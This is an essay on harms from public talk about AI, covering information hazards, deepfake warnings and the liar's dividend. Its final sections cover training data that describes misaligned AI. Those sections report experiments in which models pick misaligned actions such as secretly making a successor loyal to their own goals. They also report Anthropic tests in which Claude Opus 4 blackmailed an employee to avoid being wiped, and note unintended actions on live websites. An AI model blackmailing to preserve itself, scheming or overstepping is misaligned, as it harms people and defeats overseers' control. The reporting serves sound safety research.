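# Non-existential harms from public discussion of artificial intelligence

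## What counts as harm from talking about AI

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment-research firm Citrini Research published an essay set in an imagined 2028 in which artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over much office work and the American economy has collapsed. The next day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66% (Lichtenberg, *The week the AI scare turned real*, 2026).

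If the essay caused any part of that fall, that part of the loss came from words about AI, since the technology had hardly changed over the weekend. A harm comes from discussion if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, had the technology been the same but nobody had made the statement. Public discussion means anything that people say about AI to a general audience, including news reports, speeches, forecasts, advertisements, election campaigns, novels and public online posts.

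Some public discussion of AI concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A speech about extinction can frighten a teenager or move a share price whether or not the danger is real, and those effects count as harms from discussion.

Harm from research comes from building, testing or studying AI systems, or from the methods and results of that work. For example, a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards is a result of research. A news story that sends thousands more people to the paper is discussion, and only the extra misuse that results from the story counts as harm from discussion.

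Deployed products cause harms of their own, as when a hospital's triage software misses a stroke. Harm from products can be hard to separate from harm from research. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a projection that household electricity rates in Virginia, the centre of the American data-centre boom, will rise by up to 25% by 2030. Data centres train new models and run existing ones, so research and products both contribute to the increase. Public discussion contributes only if exaggerated promises attracted investment that would not otherwise have been made.

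### True, false and neither

True statements can harm people. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists dozens of types, and four matter most for talk about AI.

A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the exact wording of a prompt that gets a chatbot to drop its safeguards. An idea hazard is a general idea that could enable harm even without such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared engineer needs. Similarly, the idea of copying a relative's voice might be enough for a fraudster.

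An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to facts that are already public increases the risk of harm. A person who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and a prominent debate about one weakness shortens the search. Press coverage of a harmful use of AI can have this effect. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can too, because they suggest that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

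A signalling hazard arises from what a statement suggests about the speaker. Some topics attract cranks, and a serious researcher who studies one may unfairly lose standing. This also harms society if the most capable people avoid the topic or use needless formalism to look respectable.

Bostrom declined to estimate how often such harm occurs or to weigh it against the benefits of knowledge. His catalogue includes trivial harms, such as spoilers. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, an information hazard is a risk, so an article about a worrying technology can be one even if the technology turns out to be safe. The post adds that the label requires a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise it would apply to all of biology.

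Bostrom's definition excludes false information because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. Much of the false information about AI is hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence available to the speaker. Whether a claim is hype therefore depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time, rather than on whether the claim turns out to be true. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a similar definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that news articles, viral posts and endorsements create the excitement they appear to report. On that view, a journalist who repeats a company's claim adds to the hype.

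True statements can also make false ones more believable. Accurate warnings about deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or audio of things that did not happen) make it easier for someone to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The benefit to that person is known as the liar's dividend.

A good deal of talk about AI is neither true nor false. Citrini said plainly that its scenario was not a prediction, as *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) notes, so nobody could refute it as they would a forecast. Nobody can refute a frame that way either. A frame is a ready-made way of seeing what a thing is and what to do about it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three main contests between frames: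 whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from sheer scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development or speed it up.

Calling a chatbot a colleague asserts little that anyone could check, but it may affect whom people blame when the chatbot makes a mistake. Anthis and colleagues found that professionals use frames to assign responsibility, among other things. Bostrom's catalogue includes a similar harm, the evocation hazard, in which a vivid account of an event triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

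### From a statement to a loss

Whatever its content, a statement usually does harm by changing what some of the people it reaches believe, so that some of them act differently and leave someone worse off. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a message that everyone sees achieves nothing if no one understands it. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on development campaigns, concludes that a campaign is only as strong as its weakest step.

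In its simplest form the arithmetic is:

expected harm = reach × share persuaded × share of those persuaded who act × loss per act

Suppose many people read a forecast that AI will soon make some profession worthless, and some of them drop out of a training course and lose their fees. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Reach | Share persuaded | Share of those who act | Loss per act | Expected harm |
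|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 1% | 2% | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Hardly anyone acts | 10 million | 1% | 0.02% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Hardly anyone acts, ten times the audience | 100 million | 1% | 0.02% | $5,000 | $1 million |

In the starting case, 100,000 people believe the forecast and 2,000 of them drop out. If the share who act were a hundred times smaller, only 20 would drop out, even though just as many people read and believed the forecast. With ten times the audience, 200 would drop out, still a tenth of the original number. An essay's view count is therefore poor evidence of how much harm it did, and so is a poll showing that readers believed it.

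Estimated persuasion rates can be small, and they depend heavily on how many people a message is assumed to have reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, estimated how such rhetoric affects whether people donate. It persuaded about 0.94% of those who would not otherwise have donated if it reached everyone it could have, or about 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of them. Researchers therefore need to know how many people a message reached before they can tell how persuasive it was.

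The formula also treats readers as acting independently, but investors react to one another. One person's sale lowers the price, which gives the next person a reason to sell. Claudio Irigoyen, a Bank of America economist quoted by Lichtenberg, compared the February sell-off to a bank run that starts from an unfounded rumour. In a run, people who never believed the rumour may still withdraw their money because they expect others to. Two kinds of harm also skip parts of the chain. Fear can be a loss in itself, even if nobody acts on it, and text later used to train a language model can affect the model without persuading any human reader.

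Researchers study knock-on losses using the social amplification of risk framework, which a group at Clark University and Decision Research introduced in 1988 to explain why some modest hazards cause uproar while some serious ones cause hardly any. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes how scientists, agencies, news outlets and friends strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it along. The effects spread outward and include lost sales, lower house prices, higher insurance costs, distrust of institutions and sometimes riots. The talk can also increase the original hazard. For example, false stories about vaccines lead some people to refuse them, which leads to more disease.

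Public discussion of a technology can lower people's view of its benefits even after their alarm about its risks has faded. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes work by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which heavier media coverage raised the public's sense of risk and lowered its sense of benefit. The sense of risk fell again as coverage declined, but the sense of benefit stayed lower for at least a year.

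Critics of the framework say that nobody can test it and that at best it describes events after they happen. Its defenders reply that a framework can organise evidence without predicting anything. That seems fair, but it means that for AI the framework can only suggest where to look for losses. Someone still has to show that a loss occurred and that public discussion caused it.

### The same technology without the statement

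To show that, one has to compare the world as it is with a world that has the same AI systems and lacks the statement. Economists who study persuasion have made the comparison precise. The persuasion rate, as Jun and Lee define it in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), is the share of people who would act after receiving a message, among those who would not have acted without it. Leaving out everyone who would have acted anyway removes what Jun and Lee call "preaching to the converted". If a message never puts anyone off the act, then:

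persuasion rate = (share who act with the message − share who act without it) ÷ (1 − share who act without it)

In another invented example, 30% of students would drop a course without having read a forecast and 37% would drop it after reading one. The persuasion rate is 7 ÷ 70, or 10%. Assigning blame requires a different ratio. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) examines what share of the people who acted after exposure needed the message in order to act. Here that share is 7 ÷ 37, or about 19%. The other four-fifths of the dropouts had read the forecast but would have left anyway, and a reporter who interviewed them could easily blame the forecast for all their departures.

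Nobody observes the 30%, and it is especially hard to estimate for AI because the technology and the talk about it have grown together. DePorre called the essay the primary reason for the February sell-off, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the essay may have partly caused it, and noted that markets had already had a year of AI-related sell-offs. Lichtenberg also describes an earlier warning by the AI executive Matt Shumer, which drew 85 million views, and a January note from the research firm Unicus that resembled Citrini's scenario. Without the essay, investors would still have had these other warnings to worry about. The effect of any single statement can therefore be close to zero even if the combined effect of all of them is large.

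Developments in AI can also cause public discussion of it. Some critics hold that warnings of extinction inflated excitement about AI and investment in it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the chatbot ChatGPT drew the interest and the money, and that the faster development that followed prompted the warnings.

It is similarly hard to tell how much public discussion has affected opinion of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that across 30 countries in 2025, 59% of adults agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said that such products made them nervous. Americans are more pessimistic. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and 9% said it does more good than harm. Speeches and headlines may have worsened Americans'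 views, but so may their own experience with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

A survey that asks people what they have heard and what they think does not show whether the first caused the second, because people choose what they read and watch. Jun and Lee show how a correlation can mislead with the example of Fox News viewers, who may vote Republican because of the channel or may watch it because they already lean Republican. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to see how trust in AI and perceived risk relate to support for regulation. It adjusted for factors such as gender, income, education, politics and how often people encountered AI in the news, but adjustment cannot remove differences that the survey did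 not measure, and the paper claims only associations.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning texts by chance, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read about language models or recommendation systems, described either in human terms or in plainer terms with the same content. For example, some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The evidence favoured no meaningful effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

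A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their view of its effect on society became much more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the readers' views had shifted than if they had not. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but their expectations about AI replacing human workers changed little, if at all.

The result for the alarming articles is less certain than the result for wording because it comes from comparing the same readers before and after, with no control group that read something else. The drop in confidence in testing is less certain still because the questions on that topic changed between the two surveys, while the question about AI's effect on society stayed the same. Substance probably changes readers' opinions more than humanlike wording does, at least in one sitting. Hou and colleagues leave open whether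 years of such wording would have a cumulative effect. They measured opinions right after the reading, which gives some idea of what share of readers were persuaded but not of what share go on to act.

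## Warnings about deepfakes and distrust of genuine evidence

Warnings meant to stop viewers from believing deepfakes can also lead them to stop believing real recordings. This can happen in two ways.

Warnings about deepfakes can make people distrust genuine evidence even when nobody falsely claims that it is fake. For example, a viewer might hear on the news that a computer can now make anyone appear to say anything. Later the viewer watches a genuine clip of a politician saying something surprising. The viewer cannot check it, remembers the warning and decides that the clip is probably fake. The viewer then knows less about the politician than someone who saw the clip but never heard the warning.

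Warnings about deepfakes also produce the liar's dividend, a term that Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron popularised in a 2019 law review article. A politician caught doing something wrong knows that the public has heard about fakes, and claims that the report or recording is fake. Some voters believe the denial or become unsure, so the politician loses less support.

Both depend on people knowing that convincing fakes exist, and people usually learn that from the news. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow searched five of the most popular American news sites in March 2021 and got 11,700 results for articles on deepfakes. About 62% contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "worried". The search picked up many irrelevant articles, so the figures are rough.

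### Doubt without a liar

Ternovski and colleagues tested the effect of such warnings in two online survey experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor, playing a politician, promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half of them saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. The researchers randomly assigned some participants in each half to see a warning above the video. According to the warning, computer scientists were "increasingly concerned" about deepfakes, and computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said". It did not suggest that this video was fake.

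The second experiment used only a real video of a real politician. In the clip, from a 2002 debate, Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. The 1,925 participants in the analysis all knew Romney's party, so the clip should have surprised them. At the end of both experiments, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

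| Video | Warning shown | Called it fake | Undecided | Called it real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor | No | 24.2% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Deepfake of the actor | Yes | 35.4% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
| Real video of Romney | No | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Real video of Romney | Yes | 34.6% | 40.6% | 24.8% |

The warning did not help people tell real videos from fake ones. In the first experiment, it raised suspicion by 0.5 points when the video was a deepfake and by 0.73 points when it was genuine, and the difference was not statistically significant. The warning also raised suspicion of the real Romney clip by 0.26 points. About 14% of the people who would not otherwise have called that clip fake did so because of the two-sentence warning above it, a measure known as the persuasion rate.

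The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. At the end of the survey, participants who had seen the warning were 14 percentage points less likely to agree that he had ever supported women's access to abortion. When asked instead to list facts about him in their own words, they were only 3 points less likely to describe him as pro-choice, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the question format.

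These experiments probably measured close to the largest effect a single warning can have. Participants read the warning immediately before the video, whereas in ordinary life days or weeks may pass between reading a news report on deepfakes and seeing a clip one might doubt. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how fast the suspicion fades. Political deepfakes were also rare in 2020, so participants had little experience to weigh against the warning. But people hear many such warnings, and repetition might add to the effect.

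Similar mistakes happen outside surveys. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest admitted relying on the "naked eye".

In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. A news outlet then published footage from eleven days earlier of Pretti kicking out the tail light of a car used by federal agents. The BBC verified the footage, Pretti's family confirmed it, and a second witness had filmed the same scene. *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)* describes how some people still dismissed it as AI, believing they were fighting misinformation.

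That March, a blurry still from a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to show six fingers on one hand. Some viewers concluded that the video was AI-made and that Netanyahu must be dead. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that two fact-checking organisations identified the apparent extra finger as the bulge of his palm. But when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, it answered that the footage was fake, and further videos from Netanyahu's team met with the same suspicion.

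It is hard to say how much of this distrust comes from talk about deepfakes. AI fakes of the events in Minneapolis were circulating widely at the time, so some viewers had probably seen fakes themselves. People also had political reasons to reject footage that hurt their side.

### Denying a true scandal

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much politicians benefit from falsely denying a scandal. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about the remark, but in two experiments some watched it on video. Participants then saw either a response the researchers had written for the politician or no response.

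The researchers wrote two kinds of false denial. One appealed to uncertainty and was modelled on the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's remark that "you can forge anything these days". The other blamed political opponents for the story, which invited supporters to rally round.

Both kinds of denial worked when people had only read about the scandal. In the first experiment, 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. In a repeat in November 2022, the figures were 58% after silence and about 49% after a denial. The denials won over independents and even supporters of the opposing party. In another experiment that month, 44% of readers believed the politician had made the remark when the politician did not respond, compared with 35–36% after a denial.

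Denials were much less effective against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each kind of denial against video twice, and three of the four tests showed no clear gain in support. In the fourth, conducted in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

The large effect for text is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. People can believe that a written story is false without having heard of deepfakes. Politicians could also deny scandals long before anyone talked about AI, so the relevant comparison is between claiming misinformation and simply denying the story. One of the five experiments compared a simple denial with a claim of misinformation that appeals to uncertainty. The claim of misinformation did better by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But as Schiff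 and colleagues point out, simple denials may also work better now because people know how much false material is circulating, in which case the comparison leaves out part of the harm.

They also found little sign of wider damage. Participants who read a false claim of misinformation trusted the media about as much as those who read no response. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) found that Americans who see disinformation as a greater threat are also less satisfied with their democracy, but either attitude could cause the other.

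### Can a politician deny a video?

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a very different result for video. In early 2024 they recruited people through German-language social media and a survey platform, and analysed the answers of 182, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words and imagined finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

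Politicians were rated much higher after claiming the evidence was a deepfake than after apologising. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The gap was about one standard deviation. Schiff and colleagues found a gap a tenth of that size when they compared claims of misinformation with apologies for scandals reported in text.

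Much of the difference probably comes from the design. Slurred speech can have an innocent cause, such as illness or tiredness, and an apology removes that possibility. The low scores after the apology may therefore reflect the harm done by confessing rather than a benefit from lying. The paper's own analysis supports this reading, since the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points by which the deepfake claim beat the apology. Schiff and colleagues had compared their video denials with silence. The German experiment had no silent group, so it cannot show that lying beats saying nothing.

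The studies also differed in other ways. About half of the clips Schiff and colleagues used were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen or heard before. The German participants judged foreign politicians they mostly did not know and could not vote for.

The date of a study may also matter, since deepfakes improved and became better known over time. The best evidence on this comes from Schiff and colleagues, who ran the same video experiment in February 2021 and November 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two rounds. Denials that blamed opponents failed in the first round and worked in the second, which fits the idea that denials get easier as awareness spreads. However, the second round also used a different survey company and followed an election. Denials that appealed to uncertainty,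 the kind Grohmann and colleagues used, failed both times. Study design therefore seems a better explanation than the date, although a change after 2022 remains possible.

The German experiment does give some reason to worry about video. Participants also rated whether the clip was manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. Those who read the deepfake claim gave average ratings of 5.21 for one clip and 4.12 for the other. The average for the first clip was 4.09 even among people who had just read the politician's apology. Many of them were therefore unsure about a recording that the politician had acknowledged. Participants had read a definition of deepfakes just before answering, which may have acted as a mild version of the warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested.

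### Denials in public life

On 2 September 2025, reporters asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window of the White House, and he called it "probably AI-generated". *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) reports that a White House official had explained hours earlier that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Trump may simply have been mistaken, since he argued that the windows were heavy and did not open. But he also described how the liar's dividend works, telling reporters that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (AP, *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*).

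A less clear case followed riots in France on 17 October 2026. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Real and fabricated images may both have circulated, so Macron may have been right about some of them. Because he did not identify the images, nobody could check the accusation, and viewers could apply it to any footage they disliked.

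A false denial in court can help the person who makes it even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might say that someone had cloned the voice in a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges reject the claim, both sides may need to hire experts, the trial may take longer, and the commander's supporters have something to repeat in public. Experiments that measure only belief or support do not capture these effects.

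### When extra doubt is reasonable

One objection to these warnings is that people should be more suspicious now. Fakes have become an ordinary part of politics. The American Prospect (2026) reports, for example, that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. Believing fakes also does harm. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study in which deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that made-up scandals were real, though false headlines and audio were just as convincing.

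The objection is right that some doubt is sensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability. Suppose that a share *q* of recordings are fake, and that a detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a recording which passes the detector is genuine:

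chance it is genuine = (1 − q)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − s)]

The liar's dividend is one minus this chance, or the amount of doubt that a politician can exploit when a genuine recording appears. Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 2% of recordings are fake, a viewer should have about 0.2% doubt about one that passes. If 30% are fake, the right amount of doubt is about 4.3%. (All these numbers are invented.)

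However, viewers do not know the true share and must rely on their own estimates. If 2% of recordings are fake but alarming news coverage has convinced people that 30% are, a liar can exploit about twenty times as much doubt as the facts justify. Only the excess doubt is a harm from discussion. If 30% really are fake, the doubt comes from the technology, and a warning that raises people's estimates to 30% makes them better informed.

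Extra suspicion also has to help people catch enough fakes to make up for the genuine material it leads them to reject. Whether it does depends on how well a warning helps people tell the two apart. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-made images with no lesson in a study of 1,200 Americans. The most effective lesson showed examples of typical errors, such as merged hands, a reflection that did not match the man in front of the mirror and a saucer floating beneath a cup. People who took it correctly identified 74% of fake images, compared with 61% for people who had no lesson. But they also correctly identified fewer real images, 80% compared with 84%.

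The table applies these results to 1,000 items, with different shares of fakes. For the general warning, it uses the changes in the shares of people who called the actor's deepfake and the Romney video fake. The two experiments used different videos, so the comparison is only rough.

| Share that are fake | General warning: extra fakes caught | General warning: extra real items rejected | Lesson: extra fakes caught | Lesson: extra real items rejected |
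|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 99 | 6 | 38 |
| 25% | 28 | 78 | 32 | 30 |
| 60% | 67 | 42 | 78 | 16 |

If 5% of the items are fake, the general warning leads a typical viewer to reject 99 more real items and 6 more fake ones. The warning does more good than harm only if nearly half of the items are fake, while the lesson does so once about 23% are.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often are not. A person who gets a call from a relative begging for money loses little by hanging up and ringing back, but may lose a great deal by believing a cloned voice. If believing a fake is ten times as harmful as rejecting something real, even the general warning is worth giving once about 8.5% of items are fake. It therefore makes sense to encourage suspicion of urgent requests for money, but much less sense to encourage it for all political video.

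### What might reduce the harm

Lessons like the one Geissler and colleagues tested look better than general alarm, but the evidence for them is weaker than the headline result suggests. Statistical tests of whether the lessons maintained trust in real images were inconclusive, although the abstract describes them as doing so. For the best lesson, the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of about 9 percentage points in recognising real images. With a loss that large, the lesson would do more good than harm only if at least about 42% of images were fake. After two weeks, the groups that had taken lessons were no longer significantly better at spotting fakes than the group that had not.

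Such lessons also go out of date. One of the hints that participants learned was to look for extra fingers, the same cue that misled people about Netanyahu's video. *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire* (Gooch, 2026) quotes Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, as saying that visual cues "are no longer reliable". As fakes lose their telltale errors, people who still look for them will catch fewer fakes and continue to reject real images that look odd.

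Many studies of such training cannot detect this problem. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, tested inoculation, which means preparing people for a kind of deception before they meet it. It made participants more aware of deepfakes and keener to debunk them. But every participant saw a deepfake, so the experiment could not show whether inoculation made them distrust real videos just as much. A review of 24 randomised trials, described by Tech Policy Press, concludes that public awareness has produced a useful scepticism, because people now find AI-made images less credible than they did a few years ago. Showing that this scepticism is useful would also require evidence that people still believe real images.

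Fact-checking addresses a specific false denial without encouraging general suspicion. In one of their experiments with text, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's denial with a fact-check rejecting it. The denial alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a marginally significant gain, and the fact-check removed it. That is encouraging, but participants saw the fact-check immediately after the denial. In the Netanyahu case, the fact-checks were quick and correct, but many people remained doubtful.

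A more technical remedy is for cameras or publishers to attach a digital signature that a forger cannot copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that the liar's dividend on a signed recording is then zero. But unsigned recordings become easier to deny. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recordings are fake, so that without signatures a recording picked at random has a 2% chance of being fake. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 98 genuine ones remain unsigned alongside the 20 fakes, and an unsigned recording has a 17% chance of being fake. A politician can choose to sign an official speech, but a bystander who films a beating on an old phone may have no way to sign the video, and the people it incriminates can then more easily call it fake.

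## Writing about AI as training data for AI

Text about AI could do harm even if it persuades no human reader, because developers train language models on vast collections of web pages, articles and books. These include news about AI, research on how it might go wrong and science fiction about murderous computers. A model is misaligned if it acts against the aims of the people who make or use it. The misalignment is called self-fulfilling if it arises because the model's training text describes AI behaving badly.

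Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave an early statement of the idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt such goals, and asked for experiments to measure the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also discussed removing talk of misalignment from training data.

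Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and is adjusted to predict better. Suppose the text is a story in which a ship's computer finds out that the crew will switch it off. To predict the next line, the model has to learn what computers in such stories tend to do. It also learns from general claims. A model trained on many statements that AI systems resist being switched off may come to resist it too, even if its training data contains no examples of an AI doing so. Researchers call this out-of-context learning.

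A pretrained model can continue almost any text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and reward good answers. By then the model already has expectations about what an AI assistant does, and post-training includes only a limited number of examples to correct them. In a situation unlike any of those examples, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could end up with different values after identical training in good behaviour, because they had first been trained on documents describing different values.

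Stories about people can influence models too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that took on the traits of human characters after training on 6,000 stories. The stories had more influence when the characters resembled an AI assistant, so a story about an obliging robot that turns on its owner may affect a model more than a story about a human murderer. But these models were trained on the stories after pretraining, when a small amount of text has far more influence than it would as part of a web-sized pretraining dataset.

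### Four models that read different things about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea during pretraining by comparing four models whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than current commercial models. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage called midtraining.

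The researchers trained the unfiltered model on the original text, including its discussion of AI. For the filtered model, they replaced most of that discussion with other text. They trained the remaining two models on the unfiltered text plus documents that other AI systems had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed an AI choosing to behave badly, and the other's showed an AI considering bad behavior and deciding against it. The formats included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

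The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. In one example, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety, basing 2,671 on sources such as articles and podcasts and 1,503 on textbook chapters. The added documents covered the same situations as the first set of questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so these test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

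The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount (unfiltered) | 45% | 40% |
| Very little (filtered) | 31% | 22% |
| The usual amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most relevant to public discussion because it concerns text that people wrote. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 14 percentage points more often on the article questions and 18 points more often on the textbook questions. However, this does not show that alarming text caused the difference. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and targeted discussion of AI in general as well as passages about malicious machines, so it would also have removed enthusiastic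 product reviews. The filtered model may also have scored better partly because it was trained on very little text about AI deceiving its developers and so had little information about how or why an AI might do it.

Adding text about AI behaving badly had a much weaker effect. It raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions. The increase may reflect how closely the added documents matched the article questions. One commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that this resemblance explained much of the overall effect. The resemblance cannot explain the whole effect, because the documents about AI behaving well also cut the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%.

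A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so a score of 51% does not indicate a general preference for bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary if they repeated the training. A gap of 6 points could be due to chance, although a gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be.

A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed examples that seemed likely to cause misbehaviour from a set of chat transcripts. Models trained on the remaining transcripts usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in an audit of their behaviour in open-ended conversations.

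Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again on the article questions. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about AI behaving well did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra text about AI behaving badly now did better than the unfiltered model, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on plenty of examples of it.

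That result is strong evidence against the idea that more writing about dangerous AI makes finished models more dangerous. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the damage lasted through post-training. According to an early summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material also partly undid the post-training, and the models moved back towards their earlier rates. Businesses often train a finished model further for their own purposes, which might bring back behaviour that the developer thought it had removed.

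### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has published evidence from a much more capable model. In 2025 the company released tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. The people in the scenario were invented, so nobody was hurt, but Claude models have since taken unintended actions on live websites during company tests.

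*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the blackmail came from. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, either while teaching good behaviour or while teaching other skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model could not use tools such as email.

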